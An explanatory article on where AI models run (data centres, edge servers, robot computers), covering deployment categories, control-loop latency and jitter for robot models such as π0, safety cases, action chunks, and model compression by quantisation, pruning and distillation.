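# Software-based and embedded AI: where a model runs, how fast it must act, and how it can be updated, monitored and limited

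## What it means for AI to be hosted, downloaded or embedded

Embedded AI runs on a computer inside a machine, such as a factory robot, a drone or a self-driving car, and helps control what the machine physically does. People usually contrast it with software-based AI, which runs on a server, a laptop or a phone and returns text, images or other data. Where a model runs affects how quickly it can react, whether it keeps working through a network failure, and who can change it, observe its behaviour or switch it off.

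### Weights, training and inference

Most current AI systems, whether software-based or embedded, use neural networks. A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a camera image, passes them through successive layers of simple arithmetic, and outputs other numbers. Each connection between layers multiplies the number passing through it by a factor called a weight. If x is the input and w is the set of all the weights, the output is y = f(x, w). Changing w can therefore change the output for the same camera image.

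Training sets the weights. *A definition of AI* (2018), by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, explains the process with the example of a cleaning robot. Developers collect many pictures of floors and label each one clean or dirty. During training, a computer adjusts the weights to shrink the gap between the network's answers and the labels. The developers then test the network on pictures that were not used in training. Some error always remains, though it is usually small.

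Inference means running the trained model on new input to get an output. The weights normally stay fixed during inference, so a model in use does not learn from its mistakes until someone trains it again. However, *Edge AI*, an overview by the engineering association IEEE, describes devices that retrain a small part of a network on local data and keep the rest fixed. Under the EU's AI Act, a system may learn while in use but need not do so to count as AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025).

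### The control loop

A machine that acts on its surroundings repeats a cycle called the control loop. A sensor takes a reading, the model computes an output from it, and the output becomes a command that drives a motor. In the expert group's example, the camera photographs the floor, the model classifies the picture as dirty, and a signal starts the vacuum cleaner. Vacuuming changes the floor, so the next picture will differ.

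Robots that follow spoken or written instructions often use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. One widely used example, π0 from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, has about 2.7 billion weights: 400 million in the part that processes images, 2 billion in a language model, and 300 million in the part that generates movements. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) describes π0's inputs and outputs when it controls a robot with two arms. Three cameras supply one image each. The model divides each image into 256 pieces and adds 32 pieces for the instruction, for a total of 800. One run of inference then outputs 50 successive actions. Each action has 14 numbers, one for each direction in which the arms can move independently, so a run produces 700 numbers.

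Such a batch of actions is called an action chunk. The robot can carry out the whole chunk before the model runs again, or only the first few actions. Carrying out more of the chunk gives smoother motion and requires fewer runs of the model, but the robot acts for longer on out-of-date images.

*VLA-HWBench (2026)*, a benchmark for robot models on small computers, covers the whole path from camera to command. An ordinary processor prepares the images, and the data moves to the chip that runs the model. The model then encodes the images, reads them in together with the instruction and generates the actions. Latency is the time from the sensor reading to the resulting command. The model's output may specify joint positions, speeds or turning forces, which a conventional motor controller carries out.

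Some models inside machines don't control movement directly. In many cars, a model only detects pedestrians and lane markings, and other software decides whether to brake. The model still helps control the car, because the braking depends on what it detects.

### Three kinds of deployment, and the edge server

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers. The user's device sends it a question or an image over a network and gets an output back, while the weights stay with the provider. A downloaded model's weights are stored on the user's own computer or phone, where the model runs as ordinary software. An embedded model runs on a computer inside a machine and helps control its physical behaviour.

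An edge server is a server close to the machine, for example in the same factory. It runs the model so that neither the machine nor the provider's data centre has to. A robot can send its camera images to the edge server over a local network and receive commands in return. The robot then does not need a powerful computer of its own, but it does need the local connection.

The word "edge" also has a wider use, which causes some confusion. IEEE applies "edge AI" to any model that runs on or near the device producing the data. This covers models on phones, cameras, vehicles and industrial gateways. *Edge Artificial Intelligence* (Abou Ali and Dornaika, 2025), a review of 79 studies, likewise sorts systems along a line from the device, through nearby network equipment, to the cloud. Both usages are based on distance, so a photo app on a phone and the steering model of a drone can be at the same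 point on that line.

These terms describe how someone has deployed a model, and one model can fit several of them. Physical Intelligence has published weights for π0 and its successor π0.5, and the same family of models turns up in all the positions described above:

- On an edge server. *Running openpi models remotely*, part of the documentation for the published weights, explains how to start a "policy server", a program that holds the model and answers a robot's requests from a more powerful machine. *DROID Policies in openpi* gives a case. The laptop that controls the DROID research robot has no powerful graphics processor (GPU, the type of chip that does most of the arithmetic), so it queries a second computer that has one.
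- On a computer of the kind that robots carry. Jetson AI Lab's *OpenPi π₀.₅ on Jetson Thor* is a tutorial for running π0.5 on the Jetson AGX Thor, a compact NVIDIA computer. On a desk, this is a downloaded model. Once someone builds the computer into a robot and connects the output to its motors, it is an embedded one.
- In a data centre. Modal (2026), which sells cloud computing and has an interest in the story, reports that Physical Intelligence normally downloads its models to a GPU on each robot but also runs some of them on Modal's servers. The robot then sends observations and receives actions over a network connection that stays open.

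The copies' weights don't have to be identical. The copy in the Jetson tutorial, for instance, stores them at lower precision. The model still does the same job in each place, but it runs on a different computer, with a different link between that computer and the motors.

### Why "software or hardware" is too coarse

Official documents have often divided AI into two kinds. In a 2018 passage that the High-Level Expert Group on AI took as its starting point, the European Commission distinguished systems that are "purely software-based, acting in the virtual world", such as search engines and voice assistants, from those "embedded in hardware devices", such as robots, autonomous cars and drones.

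The examples are clear, but the two categories are hard to separate because an embedded model is also software. Lee and Seshia (2017), in *Introduction to Embedded Systems*, note that the vast majority of computers are ones people hardly notice, such as those in engines, brakes, airbags and factory robots, and they call the programs on these computers embedded software. A chatbot also depends on hardware, including processors, memory and network equipment. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission counts both hardware and software components as part of the "machine" in an AI system.

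The older division also combines where a model runs with whether it acts on the physical world, but one does not determine the other. When Physical Intelligence runs a model in a data centre to move a robot arm, the model acts on the physical world from outside the device. A wildlife camera that identifies animals has its model inside the device but does not move anything.

*Recital 12* of the EU's AI Act defines a component as embedded if it is physically part of a product, and non-embedded if it serves the product's function without being built into it. A data-centre model that steers a robot could count as non-embedded. The recital treats a system's influence on "physical and virtual environments" as a separate matter.

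Factory automation shows that the boundary between embedded and hosted software can move. In January 2026 Audi described a body shop in Neckarsulm, Germany, where software controllers on a central computing platform have replaced hardware controllers on the production lines and coordinate around 100 robots. The controllers are not AI models, but Audi plans to move one AI system, which finds weld splatter on the underside of car bodies, to the platform. A function that once needed its own hardware beside the line is now a program that can run elsewhere while still controlling physical robots.

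### Four questions and five cases

Four separate questions describe a deployment more exactly than the two-way split.

Inference can run in a data centre, on an edge server, on a user's computer or on the machine the model is embedded in. It can also be split. Jiang and colleagues describe robot designs in which a large model interprets the scene at a low rate while a small one generates movements at a higher rate. The two models can run on different computers.

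Whether a model's output moves something physical depends on what someone has connected to the model. A model that prints "turn left" on a screen moves nothing until its output goes to a steering motor. The European Commission makes a similar point about outputs in general, saying that a recommendation becomes a decision if a system applies it automatically instead of leaving a person to evaluate it.

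*Who can change the weights?* This means who can, in practice, install a different set of weights, regardless of who produced them. The company that trained a model may have no access to the computers that run it.

The effect of a network failure depends on which network fails. A factory may lose its internet connection while the local link between a robot and its server still works, or the other way round.

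The table lists answers to these questions for five cases. The robotaxi answers apply to a company that owns its cars and controls their software, and the drone answers apply to a model that steers the drone without a radio link during flight.

| Case | Where inference runs | Whether the output moves something physical | Who can change the weights | What happens when the network fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
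| Chatbot | The provider's servers | No, a person reads it | The provider, on its own servers | The user gets no answer |
| Model downloaded to a laptop | The laptop | No, unless the user connects it to a machine | The user; the developer can only offer a new version | The model keeps running |
| Factory arm served by an edge server | A server in the factory | Yes | Whoever manages the server: the factory or its supplier | Without internet, the arm can go on working; without the local link, it gets no new commands from the model |
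| Operator-owned robotaxi | A computer in the car | Yes | The operator, for its whole fleet | The model keeps running, but the car loses contact with the operator's staff |
| Drone flying without a link | A computer on the drone | Yes | Whoever maintains the drone, on the ground; nobody during the flight | Nothing changes, because the model uses no link |

The answers do not follow a scale from software to hardware. The robotaxi and the drone both move and carry their model on board, but the robotaxi's operator can access the model between trips or whenever the car has a connection, while nobody can access the drone's until it lands. The laptop and the drone have little in common except that neither needs a network to run its model.

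A robotaxi can also be easier to update than a downloaded model, even though its model is built into a car. The operator knows where its cars are and which version each one runs, and it can send new weights wirelessly in an over-the-air (OTA) update. The developer of a downloaded model may not know who has copies. Some copies are on computers that are never online, and users who prefer the old version can keep it. The difference depends on who controls the computer. A privately owned car could therefore need its own row, since its owner may be able to delay the manufacturer's update.

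Engineers specify the places, speeds and other conditions in which an automated machine is meant to work as its operational design domain, which none of the four questions covers. A robotaxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city, at up to 70 kilometres per hour, by day or night but not in snow. If it starts to snow, the car is outside its domain, even if it has not moved and its weights, computer and network connection are unchanged. It should then reach a minimal risk condition, which usually means coming to a stop.

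## How fast the machine must react, and where the computation should run

A model on a server can react faster than an embedded one, even though it has to wait for a network. A server can hold a much more powerful processor than a robot can carry, and the computing time this saves may exceed the time lost on the network. Which is faster depends on the model, the two processors and the link between them. Designers also need to know how much the delay varies, since a machine that usually reacts in time can still cause an accident when it doesn't.

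### Latency, jitter and deadlines

Latency varies from one control cycle to the next, which engineers call jitter. In *VLA-HWBench*, the robot model OpenVLA-OFT had a median latency of 250 milliseconds (ms) on the Jetson AGX Thor robot computer, but the middle 90% of its runs ranged from 243 to 360 ms. On a computer with an AMD processor, the same model had higher latency but less jitter, with a median of 495 ms and the middle 90% of runs between 492 and 498 ms.

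A deadline is the time by which a command must arrive. It is hard if a late command counts as a failure, however good the command is, and soft if a late command is merely less useful.

Motor control has hard deadlines. A robot joint's controller compares the joint's position with its target and corrects the motor's force, often hundreds or thousands of times a second. If a correction comes late, the joint has already moved, and a force that was right a moment earlier can push it past the target. Choosing a route usually has a soft deadline, because a delivery robot that takes an extra second to pick a corridor only arrives a second later.

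The maker of a machine that could hurt someone often has to write a safety case, a documented argument that the machine is acceptably safe for a particular use. The argument has to hold for the longest delay that can occur, because a single late response can cause a collision even if every other response is on time. A low average delay doesn't rule out a late response. Suppose a remote model answers in 27.8 ms in 999 cycles out of 1,000 and takes two seconds in the remaining one, for an average of just under 30 ms. An on-board model that always takes 52.6 ms has a worse average, but its longest delay is about 38 times shorter.

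High latency percentiles are more informative than averages, but neither sets an upper limit. A robot that runs its model twice a second will exceed its 95th-percentile latency about every ten seconds and its 99th about every 50 seconds. Further testing can always turn up a slower run. Designers therefore often add a timer that stops the machine if no command arrives by the deadline. The safety case can then use the timer's setting plus the time the machine needs to stop.

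### Estimating latency with VLA-Perf

In February 2026 Jiang and colleagues at NVIDIA published VLA-Perf, a method for calculating the latency of a robot model from the specifications of a processor and a network. The calculation treats the model as a series of operations, such as the multiplications in one layer. For each operation, the processor has to fetch weights and other data from memory and do arithmetic on them. It can do both at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long the operation takes:

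time per operation = max(computation ÷ processor speed, bytes ÷ memory bandwidth)

Computation here means the number of additions and multiplications, and memory bandwidth is the number of bytes that the processor can fetch per second. Adding up all the operations gives the model's computing time. If the model runs on a server, the calculation also includes a network time for each transfer, once for the images on their way out and once for the actions on their way back:

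network time = fixed delay + bytes ÷ network bandwidth

The part of π0 that generates movements has about 293 million weights of two bytes each, or 0.59 gigabytes. The Jetson Thor can read 270 gigabytes per second from memory, so reading these weights once takes about 2.2 ms. π0 refines its actions in ten passes and reads the weights each time, which takes about 22 ms in total. The full VLA-Perf calculation, which includes other data, gives 26.2 ms. A B100, one of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, can read 8,000 gigabytes per second and takes 0.9 ms for the same job.

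Memory speed can matter more than arithmetic speed. The Jetson Thor's rated arithmetic speed is more than twice that of the RTX 4090, a desktop GPU. But the RTX 4090's memory is nearly four times as fast, and VLA-Perf predicts that running all of π0 would take 31.1 ms on the RTX 4090 and 52.6 ms on the Jetson.

The table lists the predicted latencies for π0 when it runs in several places. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) converts these latencies into control steps, shown in the last column. Robots that use π0 normally carry out 50 actions a second, so one step lasts 20 ms.

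| Where π0 runs | Connection | Predicted latency | Full control steps that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| B100 | None | 3.2 ms | 0 |
| B100 in an edge server | Wi-Fi 7 | 8.4 ms | 0 |
| B100 in a nearby data centre | Wired, fast | 23.4 ms | 1 |
| B100 in an edge server | 5G | 27.8 ms | 1 |
| Jetson Thor on the robot | None | 52.6 ms | 2 |
| B100 in an edge server | 4G | 73.0 ms | 3 |
| B100 in a distant data centre | 4G, then a slow link | 273.4 ms | 13 |

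Jiang and colleagues consider ten runs per second acceptable and 100 per second high performance, based on cameras that deliver 24 to 60 images per second. The Jetson reaches 19 runs per second. In the slowest case, fixed network delays account for 250 of the 273 ms, and replacing the B100 with a faster GPU would save at most 3 ms.

These figures are optimistic. The formula assumes that every operation uses the processor or the memory at its full rated speed. Jiang and colleagues checked it mainly against one version of π0 on one GPU, the RTX 4090, where the model ran at 73% to 83% of the predicted speed. They left out the time a camera takes to deliver an image and a motor takes to respond. The calculation also leaves out jitter and outages, because it treats the network as a fixed delay plus a fixed bandwidth. It therefore can't supply the worst-case delay that a safety case requires.

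On a robot's own computer, the error may be larger. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues, 2026) reports a latency of 156 ms for π0 on a Jetson AGX Thor, three times the prediction. The computer ran at 70 watts, well below the 130-watt rating listed in *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026), and the lower power may explain part of the difference. The lunar rover study also compared the formula's result for its own model on an RTX 5090, a newer desktop GPU, with a measurement. The formula gave 108 ms, and the measured median was 225 ms.

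So the predictions are better for comparing places to run the computation than for setting a deadline. The formula also ignores how well engineers have adapted the software to each processor, which affects even the comparison.

### What measurements show

Adamopoulos and colleagues compared the Jetson with edge servers for four robot models. The servers returned results up to about three times as fast, including network time. The researchers measured the servers' computing times but took the network times from VLA-Perf's figures for Wi-Fi 7 and simulated the robots' requests, so the comparison leaves out radio interference and dropped connections.

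The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a test that included actual network transmission. The team used a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, and a navigation model with 4 billion weights that outputs the next eight points on the robot's path. Average latency was 196 ms with the model on a remote server and 204 ms with it on the robot's Jetson Thor, but the server's latency varied more and occasionally spiked. The report contains no percentiles, so the size and frequency of the spikes are unclear. The team considers on-board inference more reliable for tasks such as tracking a moving target.

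The server's lead was much smaller in this test than in the factory study. The Qwen Team had compressed the on-board copy of the model and used software tuned to the Jetson, which probably narrowed the gap. The two studies also used different models and servers, so they don't give a general ratio between on-board and remote speed, but both show that on-board inference is not always faster.

A server is faster if it saves more computing time than the network adds. In VLA-Perf's figures, moving π0 from the Jetson to a B100 saves 49.4 ms. The server is therefore faster over 5G, which adds 24.6 ms, but slower over 4G, which adds 69.8 ms.

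Moving a small model to a server can save less time. The part of π0 that processes images needs only 6 ms on the Jetson. In VLA-Perf, 5G has a fixed round-trip delay of 20 ms, so even the fastest server could not return that part's output over 5G sooner than the Jetson. A server can save more time with a large model. Jiang and colleagues also calculated that a hypothetical version of π0 with 9.1 billion weights would take about 256 ms on the Jetson and 14 ms on a B100. An edge server would then be faster even over 4G.

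Besides speed, computing capacity and battery life can be reasons to use a server. In *Offload or Overload*, Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026) studied robots that move around and handle objects. Small on-board GPUs could not run all the software the robots needed, and larger ones drained the battery several hours sooner. However, using a server added network latency, which made the robots less accurate at their tasks, and the robots produced so much data that sending all of it to the cloud was impractical.

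### Sharing a server between robots

A robot that shares a server may have to wait while the server handles other robots' requests, a delay it wouldn't face with an on-board computer. Adamopoulos and colleagues measured this effect on a server GPU running π0, with each simulated robot sending two requests a second. They set the deadline at 156 ms, the time a robot's own Jetson would have needed. When they ran the model in the ordinary way for 20 robots, the GPU missed the deadline on every request. Their own scheduling system met the deadline for 98% of requests from 18 robots but only 82% from 20. A factory that adds two robots to a nearly full server could therefore slow down all the others.

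The researchers call such deadlines strict and mention safety as one reason for them, but with a target of 98%, the deadlines are soft in practice. At two requests a second, each robot could get a late answer every 25 seconds on average, or about 1,150 in an eight-hour shift. That may be acceptable for a robot that packs boxes and pauses when an answer is late, but not for a function that has to stop a robot before it hits someone.

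The difference matters because some designs run both kinds of function on the same servers. *ROSA* (2026) describes a shared pool of GPUs that runs the models for a whole factory. The paper, whose authors include three of the four behind VLA-Perf, reports 2.44 times the productivity of another shared system and 12.06 times that of a system with dedicated computers, while meeting latency targets. One of the models in the pool checks whether a person has entered the unsafe area around a robot. If the robot relied on that model alone to stop, the stop would depend on the network and the server's queue.

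Distance also reduces the share of answers that arrive on time. Adamopoulos and colleagues repeated their test with four models, 24 robots per model and VLA-Perf's figures for a fast connection to a data centre. The share of requests that met their deadlines was 18% to 24% lower than with an edge server.

### How far a car travels during the delay

A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 13.9 metres each second. The table shows how far it would travel during three of VLA-Perf's latencies and during an assumed two-second dropout, in which no command arrives.

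| Delay | Where it comes from | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 27.8 ms | B100 in an edge server, over 5G | 0.39 m |
| 52.6 ms | Jetson Thor on board | 0.73 m |
| 273 ms | B100 in a distant data centre, over 4G | 3.8 m |
| 2 seconds | Assumed dropout | 27.8 m |

The first three delays come from a model for robot arms. Jiang and colleagues did not study driving, and a car's model, sensors and radio link would have different delays. The distances also leave out braking, which begins only after the command arrives.

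Still, the example shows why a car's designers may reject the option with the lower average latency. With the 5G server, the car travels 34 centimetres less during each reaction than with the on-board computer, but a single dropout adds about 27 metres if nothing on board can take over.

An on-board computer has jitter too. OpenVLA-OFT's 95th-percentile latency on the Jetson was 110 ms above its median, which adds 1.5 metres of travel at this speed. Engineers can reduce this jitter because they control everything that runs on the computer, whereas they usually have much less control over a public mobile network.

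### Action chunks and out-of-date images

Action chunks let a robot move smoothly even when its model is slow. In VLA-HWBench, π0.5 and another model, NORA-1.5, both had a median latency of 405 ms on the Jetson. π0.5 outputs 50 actions per run, or one per 8.1 ms, while NORA-1.5 outputs five, or one per 81 ms. The benchmark's simulated robot carries out one action every 50 ms, so π0.5 can keep up and NORA-1.5 can't.

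Chunks also change the deadline, because the next chunk has to arrive before the robot runs out of actions. A robot that carries out 50 actions a second and requests a new chunk with 25 actions left can wait 500 ms without pausing. By VLA-Perf's figures, even the server in the distant data centre would meet that deadline.

The disadvantage is that the robot acts on out-of-date images, or stale observations. If the robot starts a chunk as soon as it arrives, the age of the image behind each action is:

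age of image = latency + number of earlier actions in the chunk × time per action

With π0 on the Jetson, the image is 53 ms old at the first action and 1,033 ms old at the fiftieth. Moving the model to the 5G server would only reduce the image's age at the fiftieth action to 1,008 ms. If the robot used just the first ten actions of each chunk, the image would be at most 233 ms old. For a robot that carries out whole chunks, using fewer actions from each one can reduce the image's maximum age more than a faster computer would.

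In *vla.cpp*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation with SmolVLA, a small model that outputs 50 actions per run. Over 50 attempts at each setting, the robot succeeded 82% of the time when it took a new image after every action, 98% when it took one after every 16 actions, and 38% when it took one only after all 50.

A robot can also request its next chunk while still carrying out the current one, which engineers call asynchronous inference. For the distant data centre, VLA-Perf predicts that this raises the rate from 3.7 to 50.5 runs per second, because the network and the GPU can work on several requests at once. The robot receives answers more often, but the latency remains 273 ms, so each answer still arrives 273 ms after the image it is based on.

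### Robot trials with long delays

Nguyen and colleagues also tested how delay affects physical robots. In one trial, a UR10e industrial arm picked up a cup and put it in a basket, with SmolVLA running on four computers in turn. The time from request to answer ranged from 111 ms on the fastest computer to 3.65 seconds on the slowest. The arm made 20 attempts with each computer and succeeded in 15, 12, 12 and 14 of them, in order from the fastest computer to the slowest. It grasped and carried the cup in every attempt, and all 27 failures happened when it released the cup.

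In a second trial, they kept the computer the same and added an artificial delay before each chunk reached ALOHA, a two-armed robot. The robot succeeded in at least nine of ten attempts at each of six delays, ranging from zero to two seconds.

With samples this small, the second trial could have missed a substantial decline. Even ten successes out of ten are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%.

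The robots also stood still while waiting for each answer, which many machines, such as a car in traffic, can't do. Little else in the scene moved, so the last image still matched the scene when the new actions arrived. The delay therefore made the robots slower but not less accurate. With the slowest computer, the UR10e spent 73% of the trial waiting and averaged 5 actions a second, compared with 17.7 with the fastest.

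Long delays do more harm when the robot keeps moving. In *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested OpenVLA-OFT in simulation with images up to ten control steps old. Its success rate, which varied by task set, fell from 93–99% without the delay to 4–26% with it. According to *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, earlier research on asynchronous action chunks had mainly tested delays of up to four steps, or 80 ms at 50 actions a second. The distant data centre in VLA-Perf would cause a delay of 13 steps.

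### Keeping quick reactions on board

Designers can keep reactions quick by splitting the work between a slow part, which interprets the scene and the instruction, and a fast part, which generates the movements. The motor controller on the machine runs below both and continues to meet the hard deadlines.

The two parts can share one computer. *LiteVLA-H* (2026) describes a model for drones that runs on a Jetson AGX Orin, an older computer in the same Jetson line as the Thor. The model produces a movement command in 51 ms and a one- to three-sentence description of the scene in 150 to 165 ms. The system gives the commands priority and produces the descriptions in the background at a lower rate, so the drone can steer without waiting for a description.

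Jiang and colleagues estimated the benefit for a version of π0 divided in this way. On the Jetson, running the language part only five times a second would free computing time for the movement part, which could then run 27.8 times a second instead of 19. With both parts on a server reached over 5G, the movement part's rate would rise only from 35.9 to 38.2 runs per second, because each new image would still have to cross the network.

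Another option is to run the slow part of the model on a server and the fast part on the robot. A simple split of π0 works badly, because the movement part needs a large set of intermediate results from the language part. In VLA-Perf, downloading them takes 44 ms over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 ms over 5G. Splitting the model this way is always slower than running all of it on the server, and usually slower than running all of it on the robot.

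The Qwen Team's robots need to send much less data between the two parts. A large planning model breaks a goal into smaller ones and sends them to the navigation model as plain text with a few settings. A late message delays the next stage of the journey, but the navigation model can keep guiding the robot towards its current goal.

Peng and colleagues designed a split system, CloudEdgeVLA, in which the robot never waits for the server. A 7-billion-weight model on the server processes images and sends back a numerical summary of the task. A small network near the robot combines the newest summary it has received with the current camera image and outputs the actions. If the next summary is late, the small network reuses the old one.

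The system has to learn to work with old summaries. The researchers gave the large model both a current image and one from up to 20 steps earlier, and trained the system to produce the same correct action from either. This encourages the large model to supply information that changes slowly, such as the goal, and leaves the exact positions of objects to the small network. In one simulated test with images up to ten steps old, success fell from 94% to 81% when the researchers removed the small network's access to the current image.

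They then tried the system on a Franka robot arm that had to put a toy bear in a box. In half of the trials, the target moved by up to 10 centimetres while the arm was reaching. They compared the system with VLASH, an earlier method that accounts for the robot's own movement during the delay. The table shows the number of successes in ten trials.

| Added network delay (round trip) | VLASH, still target | VLASH, moving target | CloudEdgeVLA, still target | CloudEdgeVLA, moving target |
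|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 400 ms | 6 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000 ms | 0 | 0 | 8 | 7 |

Each result comes from only ten trials, so the difference between eight and nine successes means little, but the difference between eight and zero is hard to attribute to chance. The small network and the control loop ran on a workstation with an RTX 5080, a powerful desktop GPU, so the experiment doesn't show that a robot's own computer could run them fast enough.

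Peng and colleagues also tested delays rather than long disconnections. A summary that is one second old may still describe the right task, but after a longer break the task may have changed. For longer breaks, they recommend time-stamping each summary and giving the robot a local fallback.

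## Fitting a model into a device with limited memory and power

Developers often have to make a model smaller before it can run inside a machine. An on-board computer usually has less memory than a server, reads it more slowly, and shares a battery with the motors. The main ways to shrink a model are quantisation (storing each weight with fewer bits), pruning (removing weights) and distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one). All three can change the model's outputs, so test results for the original may not apply to the compressed version.

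### Why on-board computers are limited

A Jetson AGX Thor running at its rated 130 watts uses just over one kilowatt-hour in an eight-hour shift. In a battery-powered robot, that leaves less energy for movement. A bigger battery adds weight, which takes more energy to move. The problem is worse for a drone, which uses power just to stay in the air.

Nearly all the electricity a processor uses turns into heat. Data centres remove it with large fans or liquid cooling, but a robot's computer may sit in a sealed case that keeps out dust and water and also traps heat. A chip that gets too hot slows itself down (throttling) or shuts off, so a model may miss deadlines in hot weather that it meets in cool weather.

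Cost matters more when every machine needs its own computer. A server can handle requests from many users in turn, while a car's computer does nothing when the car is parked. Spending an extra $100 on the computer in each of 3.5 million cars would cost a carmaker $350 million.

Memory limits a model in two ways. The weights have to fit in memory along with the images, intermediate results and other programs. The processor also has to read the weights quickly enough to meet its deadlines.

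### Quantisation

Developers commonly store weights as 16-bit numbers, which can take about 65,000 different values. A 4-bit number can take only 16. A simple method for converting weights to 4 bits has five steps:

1. Divide the weights into small groups, for example of 64.
2. Take the largest weight in each group, ignoring minus signs, and divide it by 7. The result is the group's step size.
3. Divide every weight in the group by the step size and round to the nearest whole number, which gives a number from −7 to 7.
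4. Store these whole numbers and the step size.
5. During inference, multiply each whole number by the step size to recover an approximate weight.

Suppose a group contains the weights 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.04, and the step size is 0.1. The stored numbers are 7, −3, 1 and 0, so the model calculates with 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0, and the smallest weight is lost. An unusually large weight causes bigger errors. If the group also contained a weight of 7.0, the step size would be 1.0, and the other four weights would become 1, 0, 0 and 0. Using small groups limits these errors to the few weights grouped with the large one.

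A model's size in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. The table shows the results for a model with 7 billion weights on a computer that reads 270 gigabytes (GB) per second, like the Jetson Thor.

| Bits per weight | Size of the weights | Time to read them once | Most readings per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 GB | 52 ms | 19 |
| 8 | 7 GB | 26 ms | 39 |
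| 4 | 3.5 GB | 13 ms | 77 |

A typical language model reads nearly all its weights to write each token (a word or part of a word). A 50-token answer would therefore take at least 2.6 seconds at 16 bits and 0.65 seconds at 4 bits. Actual files are slightly larger than the table shows because they also store the step sizes. One 16-bit step size for every 64 weights would increase the 4-bit model from 3.5 to about 3.7 GB.

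Storing the weights in 4 bits speeds up a model when reading them from memory takes longer than the arithmetic. If the arithmetic takes longer, the model won't run faster unless the processor can also calculate with shorter numbers. Converting the weights back during inference also adds some work.

Developers can quantise a finished model, which is quick, or simulate the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. The second method, quantisation-aware training, takes more computing time but often preserves more accuracy at low bit widths.

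### Pruning and distillation

To prune a network, developers first estimate how much each weight contributes to the output. The simplest estimate is the weight's size, so in the group above they would prune 0.04 first. They set the least important weights to zero, train the remaining ones further to recover lost accuracy, and often repeat the process.

Removing individual weights saves proportionally less memory than the share of weights removed, because the computer has to record which ones are left. If developers remove half the weights of the 16-bit model in the table, the other half takes 7 GB, and a one-bit marker for every original position adds almost 0.9 GB. Many processors also gain little speed from zeros scattered through a layer. Structured pruning removes whole rows or layers, leaving a smaller network that any processor can run faster. However, a removed row may contain some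 useful weights, so accuracy can fall more.

Distillation trains a new, smaller network, called the student, to imitate the original model, called the teacher. Developers run the teacher on many inputs, record its outputs, and adjust the student's weights to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. A teacher might assign a probability of 70% to braking, 25% to slowing down and 5% to continuing. These numbers give the student more information than the single label "brake", because they show that slowing down was also a reasonable choice. The student learns only from the inputs that developers include, so it may imitate the teacher poorly in other situations.

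Developers can combine these methods, for instance by distilling a large model into a smaller one and then quantising the student.

### What happens to accuracy

Quantisation to 4 bits did no measurable harm in a robot test reported in *Vision-Language Models on the Edge for Real-Time Robotic Perception* (Ahmad, Hafeez and Zaidi, 2026). The test used a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and Llama 3.2 Vision, an 11-billion-weight model that answers questions about images. One copy of the model ran at 4 bits on an edge server, and the other ran in the cloud. On 200 questions about the robot's surroundings, the edge copy was slightly more accurate and had an average latency of 1,600 ms, compared with 1,685 ms for the cloud copy.

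The edge server's GPU had 24 GB of memory. The weights alone would have taken up 22 GB at 16 bits, but they needed about 5.5 GB at 4 bits.

The test compared two places to run the model, and the cloud service may have differed in other ways, so the result does not isolate the effect of quantisation. With 200 questions, chance alone can shift a score by five or six percentage points, so the test could have missed a small drop in the score.

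Ahmad and colleagues also tried a different model, Qwen2-VL, with 2 billion weights. Its latency was less than half that of the cloud copy, but it answered only 28% of questions correctly on Robo2VLM, a benchmark about robots handling objects, compared with 41% for Llama. On the robot's own questions, it did about as well as Llama at detecting people and following instructions but worse on spatial relations and moving around people. An average score would hide these weaknesses, which matter if the robot has to work in a crowded corridor.

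At 16 bits, a model with 2 billion weights takes up 4 GB, not much less than the 4-bit Llama. A developer with about 6 GB to spare may therefore get better answers by quantising a large model than by choosing a small one. But different developers trained the two models in different ways, so the test doesn't establish a general rule.

Storing weights in fewer than 4 bits can noticeably reduce the quality of a model's answers. The chip company Taalas used a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights for a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Its co-founder Bajic writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that this version's answers are somewhat worse than those of the same model on a GPU, though he doesn't quantify the difference. The company's next chips will use 4-bit weights.

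Multiverse Computing claims that its compressed 4-bit models outperform the full-precision originals, according to a news digest from KIT (2026), a German research university. It is still unclear whether the method works for other sizes and types of model.

A device can also run its large model less often. Lee, Shin and Ko (2026), in *IROS*, describe an indoor robot that does all its computing on board. In a straight corridor, its large model, which interprets images and text, produced the same answer for hundreds of frames. The researchers therefore let simpler software handle routine decisions and used the large model only when the scene changed and the right action was unclear. In five buildings, this reduced average travel time by 66% compared with using the large model throughout.

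The researchers' model still had to be small enough to run on the robot's computer, and it was weak at judging space and reading distant signs. Giving it a text description of the layout and any visible signs raised the share of correct movement decisions from 48.2% to 64.3%. More than a third were still wrong, so the description only partly made up for the model's small size.

### Rare cases and refusals

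Compression can make a model much worse in rare situations without noticeably changing its average score. Suppose a test contains 10,000 road scenes, ten of which show an object lying in the lane. If the original model handles nine of the ten correctly and the compressed version only four, the five additional errors lower overall accuracy by 0.05 percentage points. Developers need many more examples of the rare situation, scored separately, to detect the loss.

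Rounding errors are most likely to change decisions that were already close. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever a weighted sum, using the four weights from the earlier example, is above zero. With inputs of −1, −2, 0 and 3, the original weights give 0.04, so the model refuses, but the quantised weights give −0.10, so it complies. Both versions would refuse a request that produced a sum of 5.

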